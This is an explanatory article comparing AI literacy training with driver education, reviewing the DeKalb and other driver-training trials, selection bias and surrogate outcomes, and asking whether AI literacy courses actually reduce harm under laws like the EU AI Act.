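# What driver education trials imply for AI literacy training as a safety measure

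## Driver education, AI literacy training and the case for safety through teaching

Driver education is formal classroom and in-car teaching for people learning to drive, usually before they hold a licence. AI literacy training teaches people how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work and fail, and how to use and check them. Governments have backed both partly in the belief that people who understand a risky machine will come to less harm from it. Researchers have tested that belief for driving, most famously in DeKalb County, Georgia, by randomly assigning teenagers to a course or to no course and then counting crashes. The courses did not measurably reduce crashes. AI literacy training is much newer and is spreading quickly. This section covers whether it reduces harm and what the experience with driving suggests about how to find out.

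### Driver education in the United States

Driver education in North America has traditionally combined classroom "theory" lessons with practice in a car, in a single stage before licensing, according to Lonero and Mayhew (2010) in *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation*. One of its main purposes is to help beginners pass the licence test. Parents and legislators have also wanted it to make beginners safer once they drive alone. American 16-year-olds crash ten times as often per mile as experienced adults, partly because they are inexperienced at recognising and responding to hazards and partly because they are immature. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) notes that young drivers speed, tailgate and pull into small gaps more often than adults do.

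The first known driver education programmes date from between 1910 and 1920, and formal courses from the 1930s. According to Vault, Amos Neyhart, a Pennsylvania teacher, taught the first course to combine classroom and in-car lessons in 1932. The standard format of 30 hours in the classroom and 6 at the wheel came out of a 1949 national conference sponsored by a commission of the National Education Association. It fitted the high school timetable and is still the most common arrangement, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. States differ widely, however, and some newer curricula recommend 45 classroom hours and 8 or 10 at the wheel.

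Driver education grew from about 200,000 students in 3,000 public high schools in 1947 to about 1.3 million students in nearly 12,000 schools in 1967. In the Highway Safety Act of 1966, Congress identified it as a major crash countermeasure and offered the states matching funds to expand and standardise it. Lonero and Mayhew observe that most courses count as successful if students meet the learning objectives at the end, and that how graduates use their learning is up to them. After the Act, driver education had to change how graduates behaved on the road, and by enough to affect crash figures.

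Congress had evidence in favour of driver education, but much of it was weak. Favourable studies had been accumulating since the early 1940s, and in 1952 Allstate became the first insurer to offer lower premiums to teenagers who had taken a course. Williams and colleagues recount that Allgaier reviewed 30 studies in 1964 and reported that driver education was associated with fewer crashes and violations. Five years later, McGuire and Kersh re-examined the same studies and found "gross errors in experimental design" in every one. Many had simply compared teenagers who chose the course with teenagers who did not. A 1968 New York University review concluded that the courses had not been clearly proved either effective or ineffective, which was probably a fair description of the evidence. Supporters and critics then urged NHTSA to settle the matter, which led to the DeKalb trial.

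None of this did much to reduce the courses' popularity with parents, who believe that driver education makes their children safer. Lonero and Mayhew say it has strong "face validity", meaning that it looks as if it should work. Many states have acted on the same belief, for instance by licensing course graduates at 16 and everyone else at 18.

### What AI literacy training teaches

Much AI literacy training starts from hallucination, an AI output that is fluent and plausible but false. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an Associated Press report (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), describes a course for students in Charleston, South Carolina, that covers familiar situations such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper. Students learn that the chatbot may cite nonexistent studies in a confident tone, and the course advises them to verify any facts it gives them. At a session for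 the district's teachers, the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world, and the audience laughed when it labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". This shows well that the tools can fail, but it is less clear that it helps anyone spot hallucinations, because a false reference that is well formatted is much harder to notice than a misspelled country name.

Misuse, the other common subject, has two senses. In the first, the user misuses the system by giving it a task it is unfit for, pasting in confidential data or handing in its answer unchecked. The EU's AI Act calls the predictable part of this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from human behaviour one could have foreseen. In the second, somebody else uses AI to deceive someone, for example with a cloned voice or an invented video. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made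 or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A person can lose money to a cloned voice without ever having opened a chatbot. The two kinds of misuse also require different skills, since checking a chatbot's answer is unlike doubting an unexpected call.

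Beyond this core, AI literacy has no agreed definition. The US Department of Labor describes it as competencies that allow people to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", as quoted in THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists the department's five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring potential uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. The last two bear directly on harm, while exploring uses and directing AI effectively are closer to learning to operate a car.

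### Who requires or promotes it, and why

The European Union imposes the broadest legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. From 2 February 2025 it required both to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the duty from 27 July 2026 (date from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

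Under the present text, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what those people already know, the setting, and the people on whom the systems will be used. A new sentence adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Two new paragraphs require the European Commission and the member states to help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. The legislators give their reasons in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They say that the strict duty had burdened smaller firms in particular, and that literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law threatens sanctions.

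Article 4 still places a duty on employers, though a loose one. The German regulator's guidance, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, confirms that employers need no standardised course or certificate. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of the duty of care, particularly where harm results, and recommends keeping records. Before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers had already stated that employers had no obligation to measure what their staff know. The same document says that a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should inform them of specific risks, "for example hallucination". An employer can therefore satisfy Article 4 without checking whether staff learned anything or whether fewer errors got through. The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or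 credit scoring, where the duties to train operators and keep human oversight survived the amendment.

The US federal government encourages AI education but does not require it. An executive order of April 2025 promoted AI education for young people, and the Department of Education followed in July with guidance and a grant priority. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued its framework in February as voluntary guidance for schools and workforce programmes. States and school districts have gone further. Gecker and Bynum count 37 states with official AI guidance for schools. Utah's AI education specialist trained more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's public school teachers, and the 50,000-student Charleston district is training teachers as well as middle and high school students. *Maryland Moves To Make AI Literacy A Requirement For Public School Students* (Michelle,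 2026) reports that a new state law brings AI literacy into public school lessons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools sessions on using their own tools.

Velasco, Pal and Schneider report in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) that the United Kingdom aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, in partnership with Google, Microsoft and IBM. China's education ministry required schools to integrate AI instruction in 2025, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils in compulsory courses.

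Promoters of AI literacy training claim that it improves safety and brings practical benefits, usually both at once. European bodies emphasise safety. *Helping citizens understand AI*, on the EU's data portal data.europa.eu, calls for people to have the knowledge to use AI "safely and responsibly", and the Bundesnetzagentur speaks of minimising risks while getting the greatest benefit from the technology. The US Department of Labor mainly promises access to careers. Workers seem to want training for similarly practical reasons. In a representative US survey from November 2025, reported in Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), 38 percent of employed respondents called training in AI tools important to them, while 15.9 percent had an employer that offered any. Of those who valued it, 68.0 percent said it would make their job easier and 56.7 percent said it would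 make them more productive.

According to Velasco and colleagues, employers' courses mostly teach people to get good output from the tools, whereas the law is about whether people understand how the tools fail. They also state that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme, corporate or public, doing what Article 4 calls for. Their brief argues for their own training framework, so they have some interest in finding fault with existing courses, and those courses could work perfectly well despite the lack of evidence. Still, that lack leaves AI literacy training in roughly the same position as driver education when the New York University reviewers examined it in 1968.

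### How training can lower one part of harm and raise another

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For judging a training programme that is not quite enough, because it leaves out how often people take the risk. A fuller version has four factors:

expected harm = people using × uses per person × chance that a use goes wrong uncaught × severity

Total harm from AI use equals the number of users, times uses per person, times the chance that a use goes wrong uncaught, times the average harm per uncaught failure. This is true by arithmetic, because everything except total harm cancels when the four factors are multiplied. For driving, the factors are the number of drivers, miles per driver, crashes per mile and average damage per crash. The first two factors together measure exposure, meaning how much people do the risky activity. For AI, the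 third factor combines the chance that an output is wrong with the chance that the user fails to catch a wrong output. Lessons on hallucination aim to reduce the chance that users miss these errors.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 400 of whom each use AI 50 times a month. Two percent of uses lead to an uncaught error, and each such error costs $100. Suppose also that training cuts the uncaught error rate by a quarter, to 1.5 percent. The effect on total harm depends on what else the training does. The table gives three possibilities, all with invented numbers.

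| Per month | No training | Trained, use grows | Trained, tasks get riskier | Trained, use shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 400 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Uses per person | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of an uncaught error | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Uncaught errors | 400 | 450 | 300 | 240 |
| Cost per error | $100 | $100 | $150 | $100 |
| Total harm | $40,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $24,000 |

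In the second column, the course leads another 100 people to try AI and makes everyone a little keener to use it. Each use is safer, but total use grows by half, so total harm rises by an eighth. To break even, the course would have to cut the chance of an uncaught error by a third instead of a quarter. In the third column, people use AI no more than before but move it from routine emails to contracts, where mistakes cost more, and total harm is again $45,000. The last column shows what promoters of safety have in mind. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it", and if staff act on that lesson, two factors fall together. A test of how well staff catch errors would give the same good result in all three trained companies.

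Whether errors rise or fall also depends on the denominator. When use grows, uncaught errors per AI user fall from 1.0 to 0.9 a month, while uncaught errors per member of staff rise from 0.40 to 0.45. A company could honestly report either figure.

The identity covers only harm, and the 10,000 extra uses in the second column may well be worth more than the $5,000 of extra damage. Williams and colleagues make the same point about driving, where an early licence gives teenagers mobility they value but reduces safety. For deception by other people, the factors become the number of people reached, attempts per person, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss if it does. Scammers largely determine the first two, so training is less likely to increase them.

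### The argument from driving to AI

In randomised trials, driver education led some students to start driving sooner and did not measurably reduce crashes, even though it looked sensible, parents liked it, early studies favoured it and it did teach people to drive. AI literacy training resembles it in the ways that seem to matter: the courses are short, they teach people to use the technology as well as to avoid its dangers, and many learners come mainly to learn how to use it. Graduates may then use AI more, or trust themselves with riskier tasks, which may offset any improvement in their ability to catch errors. Studies that compare volunteers with everyone else may miss this, as they did with driver education, and so may test scores. Limits on early use, modelled on the graduated licensing that gives new drivers full privileges in stages, may protect people better than lessons do. On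 this argument, governments and employers should not count AI literacy training as a safety measure until a randomised trial has compared the harm that follows among everyone assigned to each group.

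## Crashes per person taught and crashes per driver

Most of the evidence on whether driver education prevents crashes comes from one large experiment in DeKalb County, Georgia. Researchers have variously concluded from it that the courses reduced crashes for a few months, that they made no difference, and that the longer course caused extra crashes. They disagree mainly about whether to count crashes among all the students assigned to a course or only among those who went on to drive.

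### The DeKalb trial

To give driver education its best chance, NHTSA's researchers identified more than 1,700 things that drivers do, and safety experts rated how critical each was. The highest-rated ones became the basis of a new course, the Safe Performance Curriculum, which Williams and colleagues call the most advanced driver education programme ever developed. The course took more than 70 hours, which Lonero and Mayhew break down into 32 in the classroom, 16 in a simulator, 16 on a practice range, 3 of collision evasion and 3.3 on public roads, including 20 minutes at night. Students spent much longer at the wheel than in a standard course, but very little of that time was in real traffic.

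A second course, the Pre-Driver Licensing Curriculum, taught little more than a student needs to pass the licence test. Williams and colleagues describe about 20 hours of teaching, with one hour on the road. Smith's *Research Agenda for an Improved Novice Driver Education Program* (1994) puts the total at almost 30 hours. After ten weeks of training, the same instructors taught both courses at four centres built for the project.

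The students were volunteers who said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. Within each school, the researchers grouped students by sex, grades and family circumstances, then randomly assigned 5,464 to the long course, 5,430 to the short course and 5,444 to no course, for a total of 16,338. The last group, the controls, could still learn from their families or pay for private lessons. The project cost more than $4 million. According to Smith, NHTSA expected the long course to reduce crashes by 10 to 15 percent and to do clearly better than the short one. With this many students, the researchers could detect a difference of about 15 percent between groups, which was the top of NHTSA's expected range.

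### Why the analysis has to keep everyone in

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, in caution and temperament as well as in grades, but this holds only if researchers compare the groups they originally formed. Intention-to-treat analysis does this by comparing everyone assigned to a course with everyone assigned to none, including students who dropped out or never got a licence. The result is the effect per person taught, a slightly loose name because some of these people missed the lessons. Of the 10,894 DeKalb students assigned to either course, 7,512 both finished it and got a licence. A school board can only offer a course, so it needs the effect per person taught to predict what the offer will achieve.

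In *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, Farmer and Wells (2015) randomly chose about half of 2,976 Maryland teenagers who had just finished driver education and offered them a free 90-minute lesson on avoiding skids. Only 234 of the 1,481 took it. Everyone offered the lesson, whether or not they took it, had 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days, and the group that received no offer had 8.6. The ratio was 1.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 0.76 to 1.34. Comparing only those who took the lesson with those who turned it down would have made it look effective, because their rates were 6.7 and 9.1. The teenagers who accepted were probably safer drivers to begin with, though they had only 12 crashes between them and the gap could also be chance.

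Counting only drivers breaks the randomisation in a similar way. The effect per driver compares crashes only among the students in each group who went on to get a licence. Getting a licence depends partly on the course, so the drivers in the two groups are no longer alike. The equivalent for AI training is the effect per user, which compares only people who went on to use AI.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 students in each group. In both groups, 600 are keen to drive, and 20 percent of them will crash once they have a licence. The other 400 would drive little, and 5 percent of them would crash if they had a licence. Suppose also that the course makes it easier to get a licence but teaches nothing useful about safety. Without the course, all the keen students and 100 of the others get a licence, and 125 of these 700 drivers (17.9 percent) crash.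 With the course, all the keen students and 300 of the others get one, and 135 of these 900 drivers (15 percent) crash. Crashes per driver are 16 percent lower with the course and crashes per person taught are 8 percent higher, although nobody drives any better or worse.

An employer that offers AI training to a random half of its staff could make the same mistake by comparing error rates only among those who use AI. If the training leads hesitant staff to start using AI for small tasks, the trained users will look safer on average even if they learned nothing.

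Something like this seems to have happened in DeKalb. Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison per driver is valid only if the courses did not affect who got a licence and when, or if the licensed students in each group were otherwise similar. The original data contradict both assumptions. Students assigned to a course got their licences sooner, and licensed controls reported driving more than licensed trained students did.

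### The same crashes divided two ways

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reviews the trials for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles trial evidence on health. It gives the DeKalb figures for the two courses combined. The last row of the table divides the same crashes by the number of students with licences.

| DeKalb students | Assigned to a course | Assigned to no course | Ratio |
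|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 10,894 | 5,444 | |
| Got a licence | 9,510 (87.3%) | 4,588 (84.3%) | 1.04 |
| Crashed at least once as a driver | 3,000 | 1,456 | |
| Crashed, as a share of all students | 27.5% | 26.7% | 1.03 |
| Crashed, as a share of those with licences | 31.5% | 31.7% | 0.99 |

Crashing was about 3 percent more common per person taught with a course than without, but very slightly (0.6 percent) less common per driver. The results differ because students assigned to a course were 3.6 percent more likely to get a licence, and 1.036 times 0.994 is 1.030. The increase per person taught could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.09, or from 2 percent fewer students crashing to 9 percent more. The true effect is very unlikely to be the 10 to 15 percent reduction that NHTSA expected.

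The rates per driver are only illustrative. The researchers counted licences at the end of the course or within six months of a student's sixteenth birthday, but they counted crashes over two to four years. Some students got their licences after the licence count. Smith gives 14,743 licensed students, compared with 14,098 in the table. The true rates per driver are therefore probably somewhat lower, and the gap between the groups may also differ.

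### An early advantage that faded

Five sets of researchers analysed the DeKalb data between 1983 and 1990. The first analysis was *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (1983), by the original evaluators, Stock, Weaver and colleagues. They reported that students from both courses had significantly fewer crashes and violations than controls in their first six months of licensed driving. According to Smith, the students' advantage had disappeared by the end of the first year for crashes and by 18 months for traffic convictions. When the evaluators compared everyone they had assigned, they found no significant difference in crashes over the first two years.

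The early advantage was measured per driver, and trained drivers drove less on average, which may be enough to explain why they crashed less. A real early advantage would be worth having, because new drivers crash most in their first months.

Lund, Williams and Zador reanalysed the data in 1986 and included every student. They concluded that students assigned to the long course were at "significantly greater hazard of crashing" than comparable controls. They also found no evidence that either course reduced crashes per person taught, even in the first six months in which students were old enough for a licence. A hazard depends on when people crash as well as whether they do, so it is higher for students who crash sooner because they start driving sooner. This may be why Lund and colleagues found significant harm that does not appear in Roberts and Kwan's percentages, which also merge the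 two courses. Williams later co-wrote the 2009 review that ranks this analysis among the most sophisticated, so its praise is not independent. But Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, examined the original findings and several reanalyses and similarly concluded that the courses had brought no safety benefit and had increased teenage crashes by encouraging earlier licences.

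NHTSA thought the 1983 analysis was not a fair test, partly because only half of the trained students had been driving for two years. It kept collecting records until 1986, when 87 percent of the students had at least four years' driving experience. Students from the long course still did not crash significantly less than controls. Students from the short course crashed about 6 percent less than controls, a statistically significant difference. Across all three groups, 60 percent of the young men and 46 percent of the young women had a reported crash within six years.

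Reviewers disagree about what Davis found in 1990, in the last of the five analyses. Williams and colleagues, like Farmer and Wells, report that Davis found more crashes among trained students. Lonero and Mayhew report that Davis found no difference between the three groups after the first year, and that Davis strongly questioned the statistics in some earlier analyses. Both accounts could be right if the extra crashes came in the first year, when more of the trained students were already driving.

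The short course's success is also puzzling. If the lessons themselves made students safer, 70 hours of them should have done more than 20 or 30. But the short course did at least as well in every analysis, and Williams and colleagues say that this has "no satisfactory explanation". Perhaps the extra hours helped little because students spent most of them in classrooms, in simulators and on the practice range. The short course may also have been less minimal than it seems. Lonero and Mayhew describe it as essentially the standard course, which had 6 hours of driving, and this is hard to reconcile with the single hour on the road that Williams and colleagues report. The 6 percent reduction is odd too, because it appeared over six years but not over two. Training would have had to take effect late, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The early advantage is hard to credit to the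 content of the long course, because a much shorter one produced the same advantage.

Mainly because of the trial's results, NHTSA left high school driver education off its list of national priority programmes, and federal funding shrank. In New Jersey, the share of schools offering it fell from 96 percent to 40 percent between 1976 and 1986. Lonero and Mayhew are not sure that the trial caused the national decline, since it may only have given schools an excuse for budget cuts. The New Jersey figures also cover several years before the final report came out.

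### Better driving without fewer crashes

According to Lonero and Mayhew, students in the long course showed better skills on the road than students in either of the other groups. If the evaluators had measured only skills, DeKalb would have looked like a success.

A road test score is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured result that researchers use in place of the harm itself. It is a good substitute only if training that raises the score also reduces the harm. Even if people with high scores generally crash less, raising scores may not prevent crashes, because both may result from being careful. Roberts and Kwan left driving skill out of their review because they could not be certain that better skills lead to fewer crashes.

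In DeKalb, better skills did not lead to fewer crashes per person taught. A road test measures what students can do while an examiner watches, but crashes depend on how they choose to drive when alone. It also cannot show whether a course has put students on the road sooner. Similarly, a quiz on AI hallucinations may show that staff can find a false reference when they know to look for one, but not whether they will look when they are busy, or whether the training led them to start using AI sooner.

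Smith, quoted by Lonero and Mayhew, took the opposite view in 1983. Smith argued that crashes are too rare to be a good measure of a course, that they mean little without a record of how much people drive, and that they do not reflect the full range of driving ability. Smith preferred a measure developed for the DeKalb project, in which observers record how students behave in selected traffic situations. This would give immediate results "without waiting for people to injure or kill themselves". The argument is persuasive if the aim is to improve a course by finding its weak points, but much less so if the aim is to find out whether the course prevents crashes, because the DeKalb students with the best skills crashed no less than the others.

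### Other trials and the Cochrane reviews

Strang and colleagues published a smaller Australian trial in 1982. They randomly assigned 779 male learner drivers aged 17 to 19 to one of three combinations of classroom, off-road and on-road training, or to no formal training. The trained groups did better on tests of traffic law and safety. After getting their licences, 230 of 549 trained drivers and 80 of 193 untrained drivers crashed at least once, about 42 percent in each case. The ratio of the two rates was 1.01, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.23, which is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit or considerable harm. The researchers counted crashes only from the date of the licence, so the trial also cannot show whether training led people to drive sooner.

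Gregersen's 1994 Swedish trial recruited 17-year-olds who planned to learn to drive only from family or friends, and followed their crashes for two years. It offered about 850 of them 11 hours of professional lessons, nearly free, along with coordinated exercises at home. The others learned as they had planned. Those with professional lessons reported driving more slowly and were less overconfident, but they had significantly more crashes per kilometre than the others in the first year. They had significantly fewer in the second, and there was no difference over the two years combined. Gregersen speculated that the lessons had given beginners too much to think about at first. In DeKalb the trained drivers did better at first and then lost their advantage, so an evaluator who looked only at the first few months could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two trials.

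Three trials of driver education before licensing met the criteria of Roberts and Kwan's review: DeKalb, Strang's, and a New Zealand trial with a ratio of 1.10 and an interval from 0.76 to 1.59. Roberts and Kwan found no evidence that driver education reduces crashes, and found that it may modestly increase the share of teenagers who crash. The second finding is more tentative because all three intervals are consistent with no effect. It depends on evidence that courses lead to earlier licences and on the high crash risk of teenage drivers.

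In Britain, driving examiners were giving 50-minute talks in schools about learning to drive and taking the test. Roberts and Kwan estimated that if such talks raised the number of licensed teenagers by 2 percent, 27 more teenagers might be killed or seriously injured each year. They recommended that nobody offer driver education except as part of a randomised trial.

Lonero and Mayhew report that Elvik and Vaa combined 16 studies of driver education from around the world. Across all 16, trained drivers had 1.9 percent fewer crashes per driver, with an interval from 3.8 percent fewer to no difference. In the experiments alone, trained drivers had as many crashes per driver as untrained drivers, give or take 4 percent, and 11 percent more crashes per kilometre, with an interval from 8 to 15 percent more. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from studies without random assignment.

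Driver education could still make people safer drivers, with earlier licences cancelling the gain. Courses for people who already have a licence help test this, because they cannot bring anyone onto the road sooner. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 randomised trials of such courses, with more than 300,000 drivers. The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned the review because it was paying to train its own staff. Its 26,000 sales representatives drove about 514 million kilometres in 2002, and road crashes caused 59 percent of the injuries that kept its employees off work.

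Across the 15 trials that reported crashes, drivers assigned to training were 0.98 times as likely to crash as those assigned to none (interval 0.96 to 1.01), which is compatible with a reduction of about 4 percent at most. The four trials that reported injury crashes gave a ratio of 1.12, with a much wider interval (0.88 to 1.41). Traffic offences fell slightly (ratio 0.96, interval 0.94 to 0.98), but they are another surrogate outcome, and Ker and colleagues suspect that bias in the trials may explain the fall.

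Given these results, earlier licensing is probably not the only reason driver education fails to reduce crashes. But the results are not conclusive about beginners, because 20 of the 24 trials tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records, and in some trials the education was only an advisory letter or a mailed manual. Ker and colleagues also rated the trials' methods as poor and found signs that some results had gone unpublished. Such bias usually makes a treatment look better than it is, so it probably does not hide a large benefit.

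### Objections to the DeKalb trial

Lonero and Mayhew object that the DeKalb controls were not really untaught. They could take private lessons, and they had a reason to prepare well: to keep them in the study, the organisers offered them the same insurance discount as the trained students if they passed a demanding road test. Nobody kept adequate track of how many had lessons. Almost a third of the students assigned to a course either did not finish it or did not get a licence. Both problems make the groups more alike, so the trial may understate what the courses did for those who completed them.

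This objection is fair, but it can explain only so much. If 69 percent of the taught group received the full benefit of a course and none of the controls had anything similar, a 15 percent reduction in crashes among those who benefited would appear as a reduction of about 10 percent across the whole group. The DeKalb interval extends only to a reduction of about 2 percent. By the same rough arithmetic, a 15 percent reduction would fit that interval only if more than half of the controls had found lessons as good as the school's. The lessons could still have made each driver somewhat safer while earlier licences cancelled the gain, but then the courses would not have reduced the number of teenagers who crashed.

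Mayhew and Simpson, who reviewed the trial in detail in 1997, called its results equivocal and listed some that favoured driver education, including the early advantage per driver and the short course's 6 percent. Of the studies they reviewed on all kinds of driver training, 7 found a benefit, 16 found no effect and about 7 found harm. They concluded that the evidence "does not favor the hypothesis that formal instruction has safety benefits", but recommended better courses, taught in several phases, rather than an end to driver education. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published Lonero and Mayhew's review, considers it unclear whether driver education is ineffective or past evaluations were flawed.

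Peck argued in 2011, as Farmer and Wells summarise it, that graduated licensing now makes all teenagers wait longer for a licence, so a course can no longer increase their driving as much as it did in DeKalb. If everyone got a licence at the same age whether or not they took a course, the effect per person taught would come closer to the effect per driver, and the early advantage might survive. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, cite a 2011 analysis of the DeKalb data that put this advantage at 13.1 percent fewer crashes in the first six months.

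Peck's argument is a good reason to test driver education again under present licensing rules, but not to expect a 13 percent reduction, because the licensed DeKalb controls drove more than the trained students and a later starting age does not correct for that. Some places also let course graduates leave the restricted stages of graduated licensing early, which Farmer and Wells note has increased crash rates.

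A new trial is under way in Pennsylvania. In its published plan, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025) criticise DeKalb for failing to capture how much students drove, although the original evaluators did collect students' own reports of this. Walshe's team is assigning about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17 to six hours of professional driving lessons, two hours of online training in spotting hazards, or an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts, and expects to finish in December 2027. The two main outcomes are the share of learners who pass the state driving test at the first attempt and the number of times new drivers brake hard per 100 miles. Both are surrogates for crashes, and self-reported crashes are a secondary outcome. The braking rate covers only learners who go on to drive, but a smartphone app will record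 how far each participant drives, so the researchers could also report hard braking per person assigned.

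## Who chooses to be trained

Much of the evidence for driver education comes from comparing teenagers who chose to take a course with teenagers who did not. These comparisons can show a false effect, called selection bias, because people who choose training already differ from those who do not. Most research on AI literacy has the same weakness. But some of the driving studies are large and careful, and a hidden difference between the groups would have to reach a certain size to account for their results.

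### The early studies and their critics

*An Evaluation of Driver Education* (McGuire and Kersh, 1969), which rejected Allgaier's 30 favourable studies, also compared course graduates with informally taught drivers. According to Farmer and Wells, it showed that the graduates were more likely to be female, came from families with higher incomes and went on to drive fewer miles. Drivers like these would probably have crashed less even without the course.

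Williams and colleagues call this volunteer bias and suggest that it also explains insurers' discounts. An insurer can sensibly charge graduates lower premiums because they crash less, even if the course taught them nothing. But a legislature that makes the course compulsory needs the teaching itself to work, because the course will then include teenagers who wouldn't have volunteered.

Researchers can try to remove the bias by comparing similar drivers. Conger and colleagues (1966) found that the difference in crashes disappeared once they allowed for intelligence and social class. Time's *Can Driving Be Taught?* reports that McGuire compared two matched groups of 145 drivers and then told a safety congress that there was "no evidence" that driver education affected accidents. A comparison that small could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. A California study, summarised by the California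 DMV (2020), had a more mixed result. Students who took lessons at the wheel had better records and "more socially desirable personal characteristics", but after researchers adjusted for these characteristics, the training still appeared to reduce fatal and injury accidents among females.

Adjustment can account only for traits that researchers have recorded. In Farmer and Wells's Maryland trial, teenagers who accepted a free skid lesson crashed less than those who declined it. Farmer and Wells also compared the teenagers who accepted with members of the control group matched on sex, age and the income, poverty and education of their neighbourhoods. The matched controls had 9.2 crashes per 100,000 days, almost the same rate as the teenagers who declined, so the gap stayed about as wide after adjustment.

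Because the offer was random, we can estimate how the teenagers who accepted would have done without the lesson. The control group had 8.6 crashes per 100,000 days, and about 16 percent of it would presumably have accepted the offer. If the other 84 percent crashed as often as the teenagers who declined, the 16 percent must have had only about 6 crashes per 100,000 days without the lesson. This suggests that the teenagers who accepted were safer from the start, though the estimate is extremely rough. Farmer and Wells's version of the calculation gives a ratio of 1.06 for the effect of the lesson, with an interval from 0.15 to 7.59.

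### Nebraska

Earlier licences do not complicate the Nebraska comparison as they did the DeKalb trial. Teenagers in Nebraska can get a provisional permit at 16 either by taking a certified course, with at least 20 hours in the classroom and usually 5 at the wheel, or by logging 50 hours of supervised driving. Both groups then face the same limits on night driving and passengers. In *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, Shell, Newman and colleagues examined the records of 151,880 teenagers, essentially all who got this permit from 2003 to 2010. Of these, 80,685 had taken the course and 71,195 had kept the log.

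| Nebraska teenagers with at least one | Course | Log | Adjusted odds, log against course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, first year | 11.1% | 12.9% | 1.21 |
| Injury or fatal crash, first year | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.25 |
| Traffic violation, first year | 10.4% | 18.3% | 1.79 |
| Alcohol violation, first year | 0.06% | 0.16% | 2.45 |
| Crash, second year | 8.4% | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| Traffic violation, second year | 13.4% | 20.9% | 1.59 |

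The last column adjusts for sex, race, urban or rural home and median neighbourhood income. Students who took the course were more often white and urban, and lived in richer areas. Adjustment slightly widened the gap in first-year crashes (the unadjusted figure is 1.19), partly because city teenagers crash more. The differences that Shell and colleagues could measure therefore do not explain the result. The alternative to the course was a demanding log of 50 hours of practice, so the course appears to do better than substantial practice.

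Shell and colleagues had no data on motives or miles driven, and did not know how much supervised practice the teenagers with logs had actually done. The violations also suggest that the two groups differed in temperament. A course of about 25 hours is unlikely to have cut traffic violations by 43 percent, and drink-driving offences by even more, when DeKalb's much longer course brought no lasting reduction in violations. It is more likely that teenagers inclined to break the rules were also inclined to skip the course. The course may still have had some effect on violations, since it teaches traffic law. The first-year alcohol figures come from only 160 offenders.

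### Ohio

Ohio requires anyone who wants a licence before 18 to take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, practise for another 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for six months. People who wait until 18 can skip all of this. Walshe and colleagues followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the state's road test in 2018. Drivers who got their licence at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year, compared with 158 for those licensed at 17 and 180 for those licensed at 18. The relative gap was widest in the first two months. Only 22 percent of the 16-year-olds failed their first road test, compared with 37 percent of the 18-year-olds.

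This is the most impressive part of the case for training, because the younger drivers' age should have made them more likely to crash. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where several of the researchers work, says that in states that have graduated licensing but do not require professional lessons, the youngest beginners crash the most. In California, which does require lessons, drivers under 18 also crash less than those who start at 18.

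Before adjustment, the 16-year-olds' crash rate was 28 percent below that of the 18-year-olds. Adjusting for neighbourhood income and education reduced the gap to 23 percent, and adjusting for time with a permit, failed tests and the final test score reduced it to 19 percent. The last adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since training could prevent crashes partly by improving driving skills. Neighbourhood figures, however, are a crude substitute for a family's circumstances. Lessons, permit and licence cost $400 to $550 in Ohio, so some teenagers probably wait because they cannot afford them.

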